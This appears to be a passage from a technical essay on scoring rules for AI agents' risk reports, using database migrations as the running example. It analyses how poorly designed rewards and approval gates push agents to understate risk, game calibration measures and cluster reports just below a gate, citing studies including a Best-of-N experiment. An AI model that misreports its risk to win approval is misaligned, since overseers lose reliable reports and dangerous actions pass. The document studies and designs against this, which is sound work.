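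The formula works because a policy gradient, the standard update in this kind of reinforcement learning, treats the signed gap as a fixed reward for each sampled answer and raises or lowers that answer's probability in proportion. Suppose the two options are "data loss" and "no data loss", with a true risk of 5%. The updates cancel out on average when the model gives data loss a probability of 0.05. An optimiser that instead maximised the average reward, accounting for how its choice of probability changes the subtracted term, would settle on 0.275.

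If an agent instead writes its risk report as text, the number it writes is the sampled answer, and training makes numbers that lead to higher reward more likely. If the reward is Y − r, lower numbers give a higher reward whatever happens to the data, so the reports go to zero.

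## Scoring the size of a harm, and scoring many reports together

Scoring harm as yes or no counts the loss of one record the same as the loss of a whole table. Many developers would rather have the agent estimate the damage, and then compare that estimate with the actual damage. But a spread of possible losses has no single correct summary. Suppose the migration destroys 100 records with probability 5% and none otherwise. The mean loss is 5 records, the median is 0 and the worst case is 100. An agent could report any of these in good faith, and which one gives it the lowest expected penalty depends on how the penalty is calculated.

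### The quantity each penalty elicits

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that anyone who asks for a forecast should either tell the forecaster in advance how it will be penalized, or name the quantity they want and use a penalty that elicits it. A penalty elicits a quantity if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating that quantity, whatever they believe.

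Let L be the number of records lost and m the agent's estimate. For the squared gap,

E[(m − L)²] = Var(L) + (m − E[L])²,

so the best estimate is the mean. The absolute gap works differently. Raising m by one record adds one to the penalty when the loss turns out at or below m, and saves one when it turns out higher. It pays to raise m until half the probability lies at or below it, which is the median. For the migration, stating 0 has an expected penalty of 5 and stating the mean has an expected penalty of 9.5.

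Developers who worry more about underestimates may penalize them W times as heavily. If the penalty uses the absolute gap, the best estimate is a quantile: the loss has probability W/(1 + W) of being at or below it. If the penalty uses the squared gap, the best estimate is an expectile, the point where W times the average amount by which the estimate falls short of the loss equals the average amount by which it exceeds the loss. An expectile is like a mean shifted towards the larger losses.

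The table compares the migration with a riskier one that has a 40% chance of losing nothing, a 40% chance of losing 10 records and a 20% chance of losing 100.

| Penalty | Quantity elicited | Migration | Riskier migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap | mean | 5 | 24 |
| Absolute gap | median | 0 | 10 |
| Absolute gap, underestimates × 5 | 83% quantile | 0 | 100 |
| Squared gap, underestimates × 5 | expectile | 20.8 | 57.8 |
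| Squared gap between ln(1 + m) and ln(1 + L) | mean on the log scale | 0.26 | 5.6 |
| Squared gap × L | E[L²]/E[L] | 100 | 85 |

Losses can range from one record to millions, and a few huge ones dominate a squared gap. Taking logarithms first, as in the logarithmic row, reduces their influence but also cuts the best estimate for the migration from 5 records to about a quarter of one. Gneiting sets out a safer option, using Savage's result that, under mild conditions, the penalties that elicit the mean are exactly those of the form φ(L) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(L − m), where L is the loss, m is the estimate and φ is convex. Choosing φ(x) = x ln x gives L ln(L/m) − L + m. When the loss and the estimate both double, this penalty doubles, whereas the squared gap quadruples. The best estimate for the migration under this penalty is still 5.

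A mismatched penalty can also rank forecasters in the wrong order. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process and gave the true mean each day, the "optimist" always said 5 and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. Under the squared gap, the statistician did best with a penalty of 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under the absolute gap, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. The optimist came first when the gap was divided by the forecast. An auditor who ranked agents by absolute error in predicted damage could make the same mistake, because most actions do no damage and an agent that always predicts none will look accurate.

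Some summaries of an agent's beliefs cannot be elicited by any penalty. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008), who coined the word "elicitable", gave a simple test for this, and Gneiting traces a version of it to Osband's work in 1985. If two beliefs call for the same report, any mixture of them must call for it too, because the expected penalty under a mixture is the same mixture of the two expected penalties. The variance fails this test, as *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) illustrates. A certain loss of 0 and a certain loss of 100 both have zero variance, but a coin flip between them has a variance of 2,500. Gneiting proves that conditional value-at-risk, the average loss across a fixed share of the worst cases, is not elicitable either. This matters because it is natural to ask an agent "how bad would it be if it went badly?"

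To get around this problem for the variance, the agent can report the mean of L and the mean of L², each scored by its own squared gap, and the developer can calculate the variance from the two. Alternatively, the developer can run the migration on two independent copies of the database. Half the squared difference between the two losses equals the variance on average, so the developer can elicit the variance by penalizing the squared gap between the agent's report and that number. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) studies penalties of this kind, which compare one report with several outcomes.

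### Severity weights

The last row of the table comes from multiplying the penalty by the damage that occurred, so that the agent "learns most from the worst incidents". Runs without a loss get a weight of zero, so the agent isn't penalized for overestimating in those runs. For the migration, its expected penalty is therefore lowest when it estimates 100, and this would be true even if the chance of loss were one in a million.

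Gneiting's theorem on weighted penalties covers the general case. If a penalty elicits some quantity, multiplying it by a weight w(L) makes it elicit the same quantity for a distorted belief, formed by multiplying the probability of each possible loss by w(L) and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. A weight of 1 + L still counts the runs with no loss, but it moves the best estimate for the migration from 5 to 84. Dividing the squared gap by the square of the estimate, to get a "relative" error, has the same effect as multiplying by L, so it also makes 100 the best estimate.

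The same distortion affects reports of a plain probability. If the developer multiplies the Brier penalty by 1 + L, an agent that believes there is a 5% chance of losing 100 records has an incentive to report 84%. The severity acts as the weight W from the yes-or-no case, multiplying the odds by 101.

Weights that the developer fixes before the report give the agent no reason to misreport risk. Suppose errors on live databases count ten times as much as errors on test copies. The weight is constant for any one migration, so the agent has more reason to be careful on live databases but no reason to shade its estimate. A separate penalty for the damage itself, such as one point per record lost, is also safe because it doesn't involve the report. Severity can therefore enter the formula safely as a weight set in advance or as a separate penalty, but not as a multiplier that depends on what happened.

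### When "risk" mixes probability and severity

If a system asks for "risk" without defining it, an agent can report the same number for a 5% chance of losing 100 records and a certain loss of 5. A team that can re-enter 5 records by hand but not 100 needs to tell these apart. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who warn that forecasters without explicit guidance may report different features of their beliefs, some giving means and others medians or quantiles. Two agents with identical information could then report different numbers, and no single penalty would be right for both.

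The developer can solve this by asking the agent for two numbers. The first is the probability r that any data is lost, scored with the Brier or log score. The second is the size s of the loss if there is one, scored by the squared gap between s and the actual loss, and only when data is lost. Ignoring the loss-free runs is a form of severity weighting (1 if there is a loss, 0 if not), but the developer wants this distortion because it makes s the mean loss given that a loss occurs. The migration agent reports 5% and 100, which multiply to give the overall mean of 5. If particular sizes matter, the agent can instead state the probability of losing more than 10 records, more than 1,000 and so on, each scored as a yes-or-no harm.

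Words such as low, medium and high lose more. Suppose the system converts them to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and applies the Brier score. The best word is the one whose number is nearest to the belief, so every risk below 30% is "low". For database migrations, that is nearly all of them. A developer who needs words can choose the boundaries first and build the penalty from them. For each boundary t, the agent pays t if it reports a category above t and nothing goes wrong, and 1 − t if it reports one below t and harm occurs. With boundaries at 2% and 20%, the penalties are:

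| Report | Harm occurs | No harm | Expected penalty at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.78 | 0 | 0.089 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.059 |
| High | 0 | 0.22 | 0.209 |

The best report is always the category that contains the agent's belief, but the developer still can't tell a belief of 3% from one of 19%, because both fall in the same category. At exactly 2% or 20%, the neighbouring categories tie, and no penalty can avoid that. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) shows that, for the same reason, no penalty strictly elicits a number rounded down.

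An agent that is unsure of the probability may also want to report a range, such as "between 1% and 10%". Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, review several proofs that no ordinary score is strictly proper for such ranges. The range alone doesn't determine which report is best, because different probabilities within it favour different reports. In their solution, the person using the forecast tells the forecaster how likely they are to use each method of handling the range, such as averaging it or planning for its worst end. A score that picks the method at random using those probabilities can be strictly proper.

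### Calibration error as a reward

The penalties so far apply to each report separately. A developer who wants calibrated reports may instead reward the agent for a low expected calibration error (ECE) across a batch of reports, but this favours vague reports.

In the earlier batch of 900 routine and 100 awkward migrations, constant reports of 5% and honest reports of 1% and 41% are both perfectly calibrated on average. But the number of losses in any actual batch differs a little from its expectation, and ECE counts the difference as error. The average ECE is about 0.0046 for the constant agent and about 0.0063 for the honest agent. The honest agent's is higher because its reports fall into two bins, so bad luck in one group of migrations can't cancel good luck in the other.

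The gap between honest and constant reports widens as the honest reports take more distinct values. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. If the evaluator groups reports by exact value, each honest report is the only one in its group and is at least 1/3 away from its outcome, so the honest ECE is at least 1/3 however large the batch. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. One who always says slightly more than 0.5 is miscalibrated, but their ECE still shrinks to the size of the excess. Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), honest reports spread over m bins have a chance error of order √(m/n) for n events, compared with 1/√n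 for a constant report, so with ten bins the honest reports' error is roughly three times as large.

Hartline and colleagues prove the stronger result that, under the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every report in a batch with the batch average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE because the absolute gap of all the bins combined can't exceed the sum of their separate absolute gaps. So an agent under this reward can give the average of its beliefs as every report, without knowing the outcomes, and never score worse than if it had reported each belief honestly.

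An agent that sees outcomes as it goes can also misreport later risks to repair its calibration record. Suppose it has reported 5% for 100 migrations and 8 lost data. It can report 5% before 60 actions that it knows are harmless, which brings the rate down to 8 in 160, or 5%. If only 2 of the 100 lost data, it can improve its calibration by reporting 5% before three migrations that it is sure will fail. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a sequence of this type, with blocks of one coin flip, one certain 0 and one certain 1. An honest forecaster gets some calibration error by chance, while a strategic one gets exactly zero by using the certain events to balance the coin flips.

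Haghtalab and colleagues checked the standard measures and found that all the true calibration measures had this defect. Proper scoring rules do not have it, but they are not "complete", meaning that an honest forecaster's average penalty need not shrink to zero. The average Brier penalty for honest reports of 5% stays at 0.0475 however many migrations the agent runs. This is a drawback in a calibration measure but does no harm in a reward, because the agent cannot change that part of the penalty and the average of a proper score over a batch is still proper.

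A developer who wants a calibration score that is safe to optimise now has some options. Hartline and colleagues found the first perfectly truthful one for batches in which the agent makes every report before seeing any outcome. It splits the reports into two bins at a random boundary between 0 and 1, squares the difference between total reported risk and total harm in each bin, adds the squares and divides by the square of the batch size. The final score is the average of this result over all possible boundaries.

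What makes it work is the missing division by bin size. If outcomes are independent, the expected squared difference in a bin is

(Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p).

The first term is zero for honest reports. The second, summed over all bins, has the same total however the reports are binned. The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's term by the number of reports in it, which rewards large bins. In the batch of 1,000 migrations, the usual version gives the honest agent an expected error of 0.00025 and the constant agent 0.000033, so honesty scores more than seven times worse. Without the division, both get 0.000033. The measure can't separate them here because an agent that can see the whole batch loses nothing by reporting the batch's average. Honest reports score strictly better when the mix of migrations is random and the agent has to fix its policy in advance. The argument also assumes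 independent outcomes, which would not hold if one faulty backup server ruined fifty migrations at once.

Lu and colleagues extend the construction to questions with several possible answers. They point out a loophole when the agent is scored only on its confidence in its chosen answer. Chance error is small when an answer is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, so the agent may gain by switching to an answer it expects to be wrong. Adding a small penalty for wrong answers closes the loophole.

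*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive between reports, every measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters must sometimes reward a false report, even if outcomes are independent. After a very unlucky run, honest reports look miscalibrated, and a forecaster can score better with a false report that evens out the record. Such runs can be extremely rare, though. Gokul and colleagues start from an ordinary calibration measure, subtract an allowance for chance error and add a small Brier term. The honest forecaster's expected score then exceeds the lowest achievable one by a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as reports accumulate.

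### A group's average as the target

In reinforcement learning, a model often attempts the same task several times, which gives the developer a less noisy target than a single outcome. Ma and colleagues use these repeated attempts in DCPO, the method behind the absolute-gap reward mentioned earlier. The model makes eight attempts at a problem and states a confidence after each one. The target for that confidence is the average of the attempt's own result (1 or 0) and the share of the eight attempts that succeeded.

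An average of outcomes is a graded quantity, so an agent scored by the absolute gap minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the median. Suppose each attempt fails independently with probability 5%, and the target is the share of failures among eight attempts. There is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that none fails, so the median is 0. Reporting 0 has an expected penalty of 0.050, against 0.066 for the honest 5%. The best report first rises above 0 at 14 attempts. With 16, the chance of no failure is 44%, and the best report is 1/16, or 6.25%. In larger groups the median gets close to the true probability, because the median number of failures is always within one of the mean. The table gives the best risk report for several targets under the absolute gap.

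| Belief | Own result only | Half own result, half group of 8 | Average of 8 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Averaging therefore removes much of the distortion for common failures, but at this group size it removes none for rare ones. Switching to the squared gap would fix the problem because the agent would then do best by reporting the mean of the target, which is 5% for a group of any size.

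A second distortion remains even with a squared gap, because a group average measures the risk of the task, and a gate has to act on the risk of the individual attempt. If one of eight attempts produces a script with a 41% chance of losing data and the other seven produce scripts with a 1% chance, the expected group average is 6%. The attempt with the riskier script then gets its best expected score by reporting 6%. With DCPO's half-and-half target and a squared gap, its best report would be 23.5%.

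Ma and colleagues offer a proof that the best confidence equals the true success rate, but it assumes a strictly proper score, and the absolute gap is not strictly proper. Their argument that group targets reduce noise also treats a group's average as the true probability. The method still did well in practice. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.435 to 0.128. The ECE was 0.138 with only individual results as targets and 0.209 with only group averages. A rival method with a Brier reward reached 0.139, but with lower accuracy.

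These figures don't show that the absolute gap produced honest confidences. A model that always states 0 or 1, and picks the right one 86% of the time, has an ECE of 0.14. The distribution of confidences is more informative, and it goes against the simple theory. Ma and colleagues report that DCPO's confidences were spread out, while the Brier-trained model's bunched at the extremes. The comparison changes several things at once, because DCPO also trains the confidence separately from the answer. Failures were also common on most of these benchmarks, with more than half the attempts failing on the hardest ones, so the results provide little evidence about harms with a 5% chance.

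### Averaging over time, and ranking

A proper penalty can also fail to encourage honest reports when the system averages it over a period whose length depends on the outcome. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this problem on Good Judgment Open and other public forecasting sites. Forecasters can revise a probability every day until the question closes, and the site averages their daily Brier scores over the time the question was open. Many questions close early if the event happens and run to the deadline if it doesn't, so an early forecast makes up most of the average when the event happens and only a small part when it doesn't.

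Sempere and Lawsen work through an event with a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, on a question that otherwise stays open for a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens and 2/52 of it if not. The expected penalty for an early forecast x is 0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52)x², which is smallest at x = 74%. The weight again depends on the outcome, with W = 26. In a second example, an event has a 25% chance of happening each day for several days. Honest forecasts had an expected score of 0.193, where lower is better, and forecasts mostly pushed towards 0% or 100% had 0.182. Under a corrected formula, the honest forecasts scored better, at 0.154 compared with 0.160.

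Dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length corrects the flaw. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during an earlier US government forecasting programme, where other participants voted against a fix. Good Judgment's in-house platform uses a proper scoring rule. Early forecasts on one public question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, were too high in roughly the way the formula encourages, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did this deliberately.

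The same formula can apply to agents that restate their risk at every step. Suppose a migration has 100 steps and a 5% chance of failing at step 10, which would end the run. If the system averages the Brier penalty over the steps completed, each of the first ten reports carries ten times as much weight in a failed run as in a successful one, and the best early report is 34%. Dividing the total penalty by 100 in every run makes the best early report 5% again.

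Ranking agents by score creates a different incentive, to gamble. Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments of ten yes-or-no questions with 35 forecasters. Skilled forecasters who changed their forecast on their most uncertain question to 0% or 100% at random reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it less often than unskilled forecasters, some of whom got lucky. A developer who trains many versions of an agent and keeps the few with the best scores on a short test creates the same incentive. Longer tests weaken the effect, and so does selecting agents by a lottery in which each agent's chance rises in proportion to its score.

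## When the report decides whether the agent may act

So far, the migration has gone ahead regardless of the risk the agent reports. But many developers collect risk reports so that they can stop the riskiest actions. A gate lets the migration proceed if the reported risk is below a threshold, and otherwise blocks it or refers it to a person. The report then affects whether the migration runs as well as the agent's score, and a scoring formula that is strictly proper without a gate can stop rewarding honesty.

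### Regret defined by decisions

With a gate in place, a developer may prefer to measure regret by the decision and ignore the gap between report and outcome. The agent pays C if the gate permits an action that does harm, and B if the gate blocks an action that would have been harmless. It pays nothing when the decision turns out to be right. (The formula needs to know how a blocked action would have turned out, which a live system often can't observe. The next section deals with that.)

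An agent with belief p has an expected penalty of pC if it gets permission and (1 − p)B if it doesn't. The penalty is smaller with permission when p is below B/(B + C). If the gate's threshold is exactly B/(B + C), an honest report always minimizes the expected penalty, so the formula is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of the threshold lead to the same expected penalty.

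If the threshold differs from the break-even risk, some agents do better by misreporting. Let C = 9 and B = 1, so the break-even risk is 0.10, and suppose the agent believes the risk is 0.08. Its expected loss is 0.72 if the migration runs and 0.92 if the gate stops it.

| Gate | Honest report of 0.08 | Expected cost of honesty | Best report | Expected cost of best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | migration runs | 0.72 | anything below 0.10 | 0.72 |
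| 0.05 | gate blocks it | 0.92 | anything below 0.05 | 0.72 |

A gate that is too lax has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to overstate risk. With the threshold at 0.20, an agent that believes the risk is 0.15 expects a loss of 1.35 if it proceeds and 0.85 if it doesn't, so it does best to report 0.20 or more.

In both cases the misreport undoes the developer's threshold. A developer might choose 0.05 out of caution, but an agent trained on this regret would learn to behave as if the threshold were 0.10. The regret values and the threshold are meant to express the same preference, but here they are inconsistent. A developer who wants to stop everything above 5% should set C = 19, because 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. In the earlier backup example, the regrets of one hour and 39 hours do match the 2.5% threshold.

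### The TeaParty formula

TeaParty is a software project in which a "proxy" agent stands in for a human reviewer. The proxy predicts what the reviewer would say and states its confidence. If the confidence is high enough, the prediction becomes the answer, and otherwise the question goes to the human. A page of the project's documentation, *Asymmetric Regret Calibration*, sets out an experiment on this trade-off and defines

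total regret = false approvals × REGRET_WEIGHT + false escalations.

A false approval lets through an action the human would have refused, and a false escalation asks about an action the human would have approved. This is decision regret with C equal to the weight and B equal to 1. The current weight is 3, which is a guess, according to the plan. The project plans to run 30 tasks at each of the weights 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 but has not yet run the experiment.

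A weight of 3 matches a risk gate of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. According to *Approval Gate and Human Proxy*, the project's actual gate is a confidence of 0.8, or a risk of 20%. Suppose the proxy believes there is a 22% chance that the human would refuse. It expects a regret of 0.66 if it approves and 0.78 if it escalates. Reporting 22% would make it escalate, so it would do better to report a risk below 20%. A weight of 4 would remove the mismatch. The incentive is hypothetical for now, because the project uses total regret to compare settings, not to reward the proxy.

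In the documented design, the weight doesn't affect the gate. *Approval Gate and Human Proxy* describes it as part of a running average of approvals that the project uses only for monitoring. Changing the weight from 1 to 10 would therefore leave the proxy's escalations unchanged, unless the experiment's own code connects the weight to the gate. It would change the average, for the same reason that unequal steps distort a stored risk estimate. TeaParty's *Research Provenance* describes one correction as three decay steps. If that means applying the ordinary step of 0.3 three times, each correction closes 66% of the gap between the average and the new outcome, while each approval closes 30%. A proxy that the human corrects 10% of the time would then appear to need correction about 20% of the time.

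The plan also scores each weight on a different scale, because total regret is calculated with the weight being tested. The table applies the formula to the error rates the plan expects, using 4% for "3–5%" and 1% for "less than 1%", and treats all rates as shares of all decisions.

| Weight | Matched risk gate | False approvals | False escalations | Regret at its own weight | Regret with C fixed at 3 |
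|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 25% | 4% | 25% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The experiment's own measure would favour a weight of 1, mostly because false approvals count for little at that weight. The hypothesis that the best weight lies between 2 and 5 can only be tested if every setting is scored with the same ratio between how much false approvals count and how much other errors count. That ratio has to come from outside the experiment, for example from the hours people spend repairing bad approvals.

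The proxy also sends about 15% of questions to the human at random, regardless of its confidence. Its report has no effect in those cases, so the random referrals don't change its best report.

### Averaging over every gate

A single gate can't tell a report of 1% from one of 4% if both fall below the threshold, but an average over many gates can. For a gate at threshold t, set the cost of permitted harm to 1 − t and the cost of a needless block to t. The break-even risk is then t, so each gate matches its costs. If harm occurs, the agent pays at every gate above its report r, and if no harm occurs it pays at every gate up to r. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

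harm: ∫ from r to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − r)²/2

no harm: ∫ from 0 to r of t dt = r²/2

This is half the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states the same result for medical risk models, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) doubles the costs to get the full score.

Mark Schervish proved a general version of this in 1989. Under mild conditions, every proper penalty for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these gate costs. The weights are given by the function w from the derivative condition, which is constant for the Brier score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that w only has to be positive almost everywhere for the penalty to be strictly proper. An agent that believes the risk is 5% but reports 1% is on the wrong side of every gate between the two, and each of those gates adds a little to its expected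 penalty.

A designer can use this result to choose a score. The Brier score puts half its weight on gates above 50%, which nobody would use to guard against data loss. A designer who expects gates between 1% and 20% can put nearly all the weight there and a little everywhere else to keep the score strict. If the total weight is 1, an agent that believes the risk is 5% but reports zero then adds about 0.0042 to its expected penalty, compared with 0.00125 when the weight is spread evenly over the whole scale. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents' predictions of their own success, using a smooth family of weights with two parameters. Changing the parameters changes which gates count most, but the score stays proper.

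The charges have to change with the gate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that Schervish's result assumes thresholds set optimally for their costs. If a developer draws the gate at random but keeps C = 9 and B = 1, the expected cost is 9(1 − r) after harm and r after no harm. This is the absolute gap between report and outcome, with missed harm weighted by 9, so the best report is again always 0 or 1.

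Random gates with matched charges can also score an agent that never states a number, because the score at each gate depends only on whether the agent's risk estimate is above or below the threshold. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to get unbiased estimates of proper scores from single yes-or-no answers. An evaluator could therefore ask "is the risk at least 7%?" and vary the percentage from case to case.

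### When the agent gains from being allowed to act

Under decision regret, the agent has no interest in permission for its own sake. Many reward schemes create one, because the agent earns credit for finishing tasks and can't finish a task that the gate has blocked. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that a strictly proper score rewards for accuracy and a gate rewards with permission. They write the model in terms of confidence. In terms of risk, with the Brier score, the agent's expected payoff is

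−w_C (r − p)² + w_A R q(r),

leaving out a term that the report can't change. Here q(r) is the chance that the gate approves a report of r, R is the task reward for an approved action (between 0 and 1), and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and on acting. The product w_A R is the stake, meaning what the agent gains from approval.

If approval becomes gradually less likely as the reported risk rises, setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives, for small stakes,

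r ≈ p + (w_A R / 2w_C) q′(p).

The slope q′(p) is negative, so the agent's best report is below its belief. Suppose the chance of approval falls in a straight line from 100% at zero reported risk to 0% at 20%, a slope of −5, and the stake is one hundredth of w_C. The best report is then 2.5 percentage points below the belief. An agent that believes the risk is 10% reports 7.5%, which raises its chance of approval from 50% to 62.5%. The gate works like the fee of 0.1r in the earlier table, which also shifted reports in proportion to its slope.

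For other proper scores, the shift is w_A R q′(p) divided by the product of w_C and the score's weight function. The log score's weight function is large near zero, so switching to the log score with the same stake and w_C reduces the shift in this example from 2.5 percentage points to about 0.45. Increasing w_C reduces the shift under either score, but no finite value removes it.

A gate with a sharp threshold g works differently. A small shift is useless unless it gets the report past the gate, so the agent either reports honestly or moves all the way to the threshold. Moving pays when

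w_A R > w_C (p − g)².

With a belief of 0.20 and a gate at 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.01 w_C. Deflating therefore pays whenever the stake exceeds one hundredth of the calibration weight. A larger stake draws in more dangerous actions:

| Stake as a share of w_C | Highest belief at which deflating to 10% pays |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.81 | 100% |

If finishing the task counts as much as calibration, an agent that is certain the migration will lose data still does best to report just under 10%.

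The agent need not plan any of this. Lovén and colleagues prove that if training adjusts the centre of a symmetric spread of reports, such as a normal distribution, any positive stake pushes the centre away from the honest report. With a sharp gate, however, the strength of the push depends on how often a report passes the gate by chance. If reports scatter around a 20% belief with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 2.3% of them fall below 10%. With a standard deviation of 2 points, only about one in 3.5 million does. The agent may then never receive the reward for deflating during training, and can stay honest for a long time even though the formula favours deflation.

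### The three-way impossibility

The "trilemma" is that an agent can't always be simultaneously helpful (it picks the action with the highest task reward), calibrated (it reports its belief exactly) and fully autonomous (the gate approves everything it does). To prove this, suppose that on some tasks the most rewarding action is riskier than the gate allows. An agent that is both helpful and calibrated picks that action and reports its true risk, so the gate rejects it.

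With a sharp gate, an agent can do any two of these three things, provided each task has a safe enough alternative: propose the method it prefers, report the risk honestly, and get approval. Say the agent prefers the fastest way to migrate a database, which has a 20% risk, a slower method has a 5% risk, and the gate refuses any reported risk of 10% or more. The agent can propose the fast method, report 20% and be refused. It can propose the fast method, report just under 10% and be approved. It can also propose the slow method, report 5% and be approved.

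Put this way, the theorem comes close to describing the purpose of a gate, since a gate that never stopped an honest agent would be pointless. The step-gate condition is more useful to a designer because it shows how small a stake is enough to make the agent prefer the false report.

A developer who knows the stake can allow for false reports when setting a gate. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that a gate can sort actions perfectly even though some of the reports are false. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, therefore goes too far when it cites the trilemma as proof that "a threshold placed on a self-reported number cannot be the basis of authority." The developer chooses the highest acceptable risk and sets the gate at the lower report where an agent with that belief would lose exactly as much by underreporting as it would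 gain from permission. For example, a developer who wants to permit beliefs up to 20%, and knows that the stake is one hundredth of w_C, should put the gate at 10%. Agents with beliefs between 10% and 20% then report 10% and pass, while those above 20% would lose more by underreporting than they would gain from permission.

The gate can be gradual, as long as it is steep enough. In this example, the probability of approval can fall in a straight line from 100% at a reported risk of 10% to zero at 15%. With a gentler slope, some agents who believe the risk is just under 20% would report a risk too high to guarantee approval.

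This solution turns all reports between 10% and 20% into the same number, so they are no use to anyone deciding how carefully to back up the data. The developer also has to know the stake, and if it varies from task to task, a single threshold may not work. Low risk limits are a particular problem under the Brier score. If the highest acceptable risk is 10%, an agent at that risk can lower its report by at most 10 percentage points, which raises its expected penalty by 0.01 w_C. If the stake is larger than that, no gate can separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Under the log score, the gate can always be set low enough because the penalty is unbounded. With a stake of 0.05 w_C and an acceptable risk of 10%, the gate would be at about 3.1%.

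### The Best-of-N experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the payoff formula by selection, without training a model. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, 100 tasks with checkable answers: 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 programming problems. The model answered each task 32 times in each of five runs. A program then kept whichever of the first N answers had the highest payoff. The payoff combined the Brier score against the true result with a bonus if the confidence passed the gate. They varied N from 1 to 32 and the ratio of bonus to calibration weight from 0 to 4, and set the risk gate at 50%, 30% or 10%, for 540 combinations in all.

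The researchers calculated confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model had given to the words, or parts of words, in its answer. When they asked the model to state its confidence instead, it gave 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest.

Without a bonus, selecting from 32 answers roughly halved the Brier penalty compared with taking the first answer, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Raising the bonus ratio from 0 to 4, while still selecting from 32 answers, increased the penalty by 0.113, or 41% (d = 1.10). Deflation on risky tasks tended to grow with the bonus and then levelled off, as the step-gate condition predicts.

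Reports also clustered just below the gate. With the gate at 30% risk, 65.8% of the selected answers to risky tasks had a reported risk within 10 percentage points below it, compared with 18.6% of first answers. Choosing answers at random gave 19.2%, so the payoff caused the clustering. All five main tests led to the same conclusions on two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

The largest effect size, 5.35, is the least informative. It compares how much the model understates risk on tasks it usually fails with how much it does so on tasks it usually gets right. Random selection produced a larger value, 6.47, because the model was already overconfident on hard tasks. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that counting individual answers instead of tasks inflates the figure.

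The experiment shows that the formula selects deflated reports when the available answers include some, but the researchers leave open whether a trained model would learn to produce them. The selecting program also used information about whether each answer was correct. It could match high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones, so some of the improvement without a bonus came from hindsight.

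### Three assumptions behind the trilemma

The result needs calibration in its strict sense, where each report equals the agent's belief about that particular action. Ordinary calibration is too weak. If the earlier batch of 1,000 migrations had to pass a 10% gate, an agent that reported 5% every time would be calibrated, could pick whichever actions it liked and would always get permission. It would escape the trilemma, but the gate would let through 100 migrations that each had a 41% risk. Lovén and colleagues make the same objection to the weaker definition.

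**The model assumes the agent knows its own risk exactly**, as a private belief p. A language model may have no such number, and Lovén and colleagues present the belief as a simplified way to describe what training rewards. If training rewards low reports, the language model might come to hold one private estimate and another for the gate, or it might just become overconfident. The theory doesn't distinguish between the two, and both get dangerous actions past the gate. The gate relies on the agent's report because the belief is private. If the developer can measure the risk independently, for instance by running the migration on a copy of the database, the gate can use that measurement instead.

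A designer can most easily change the assumption about what the agent gains from approval. In the model, approval is worth the same non-negative amount to the agent whatever the risk. If the agent gets equal credit when a person takes over a blocked task, it gains nothing from approval, and honest reporting remains optimal under the Brier score. The designer can also make the agent share in the harm. Suppose it earns 1 for a permitted migration that goes well, loses 9 for one that loses data and gets 0 if the gate blocks it. At a 20% risk, permission is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the agent would rather be blocked. Permission is worth having only below a 10% risk, so with the gate at 10%, this reward and the Brier score both favour the honest report.

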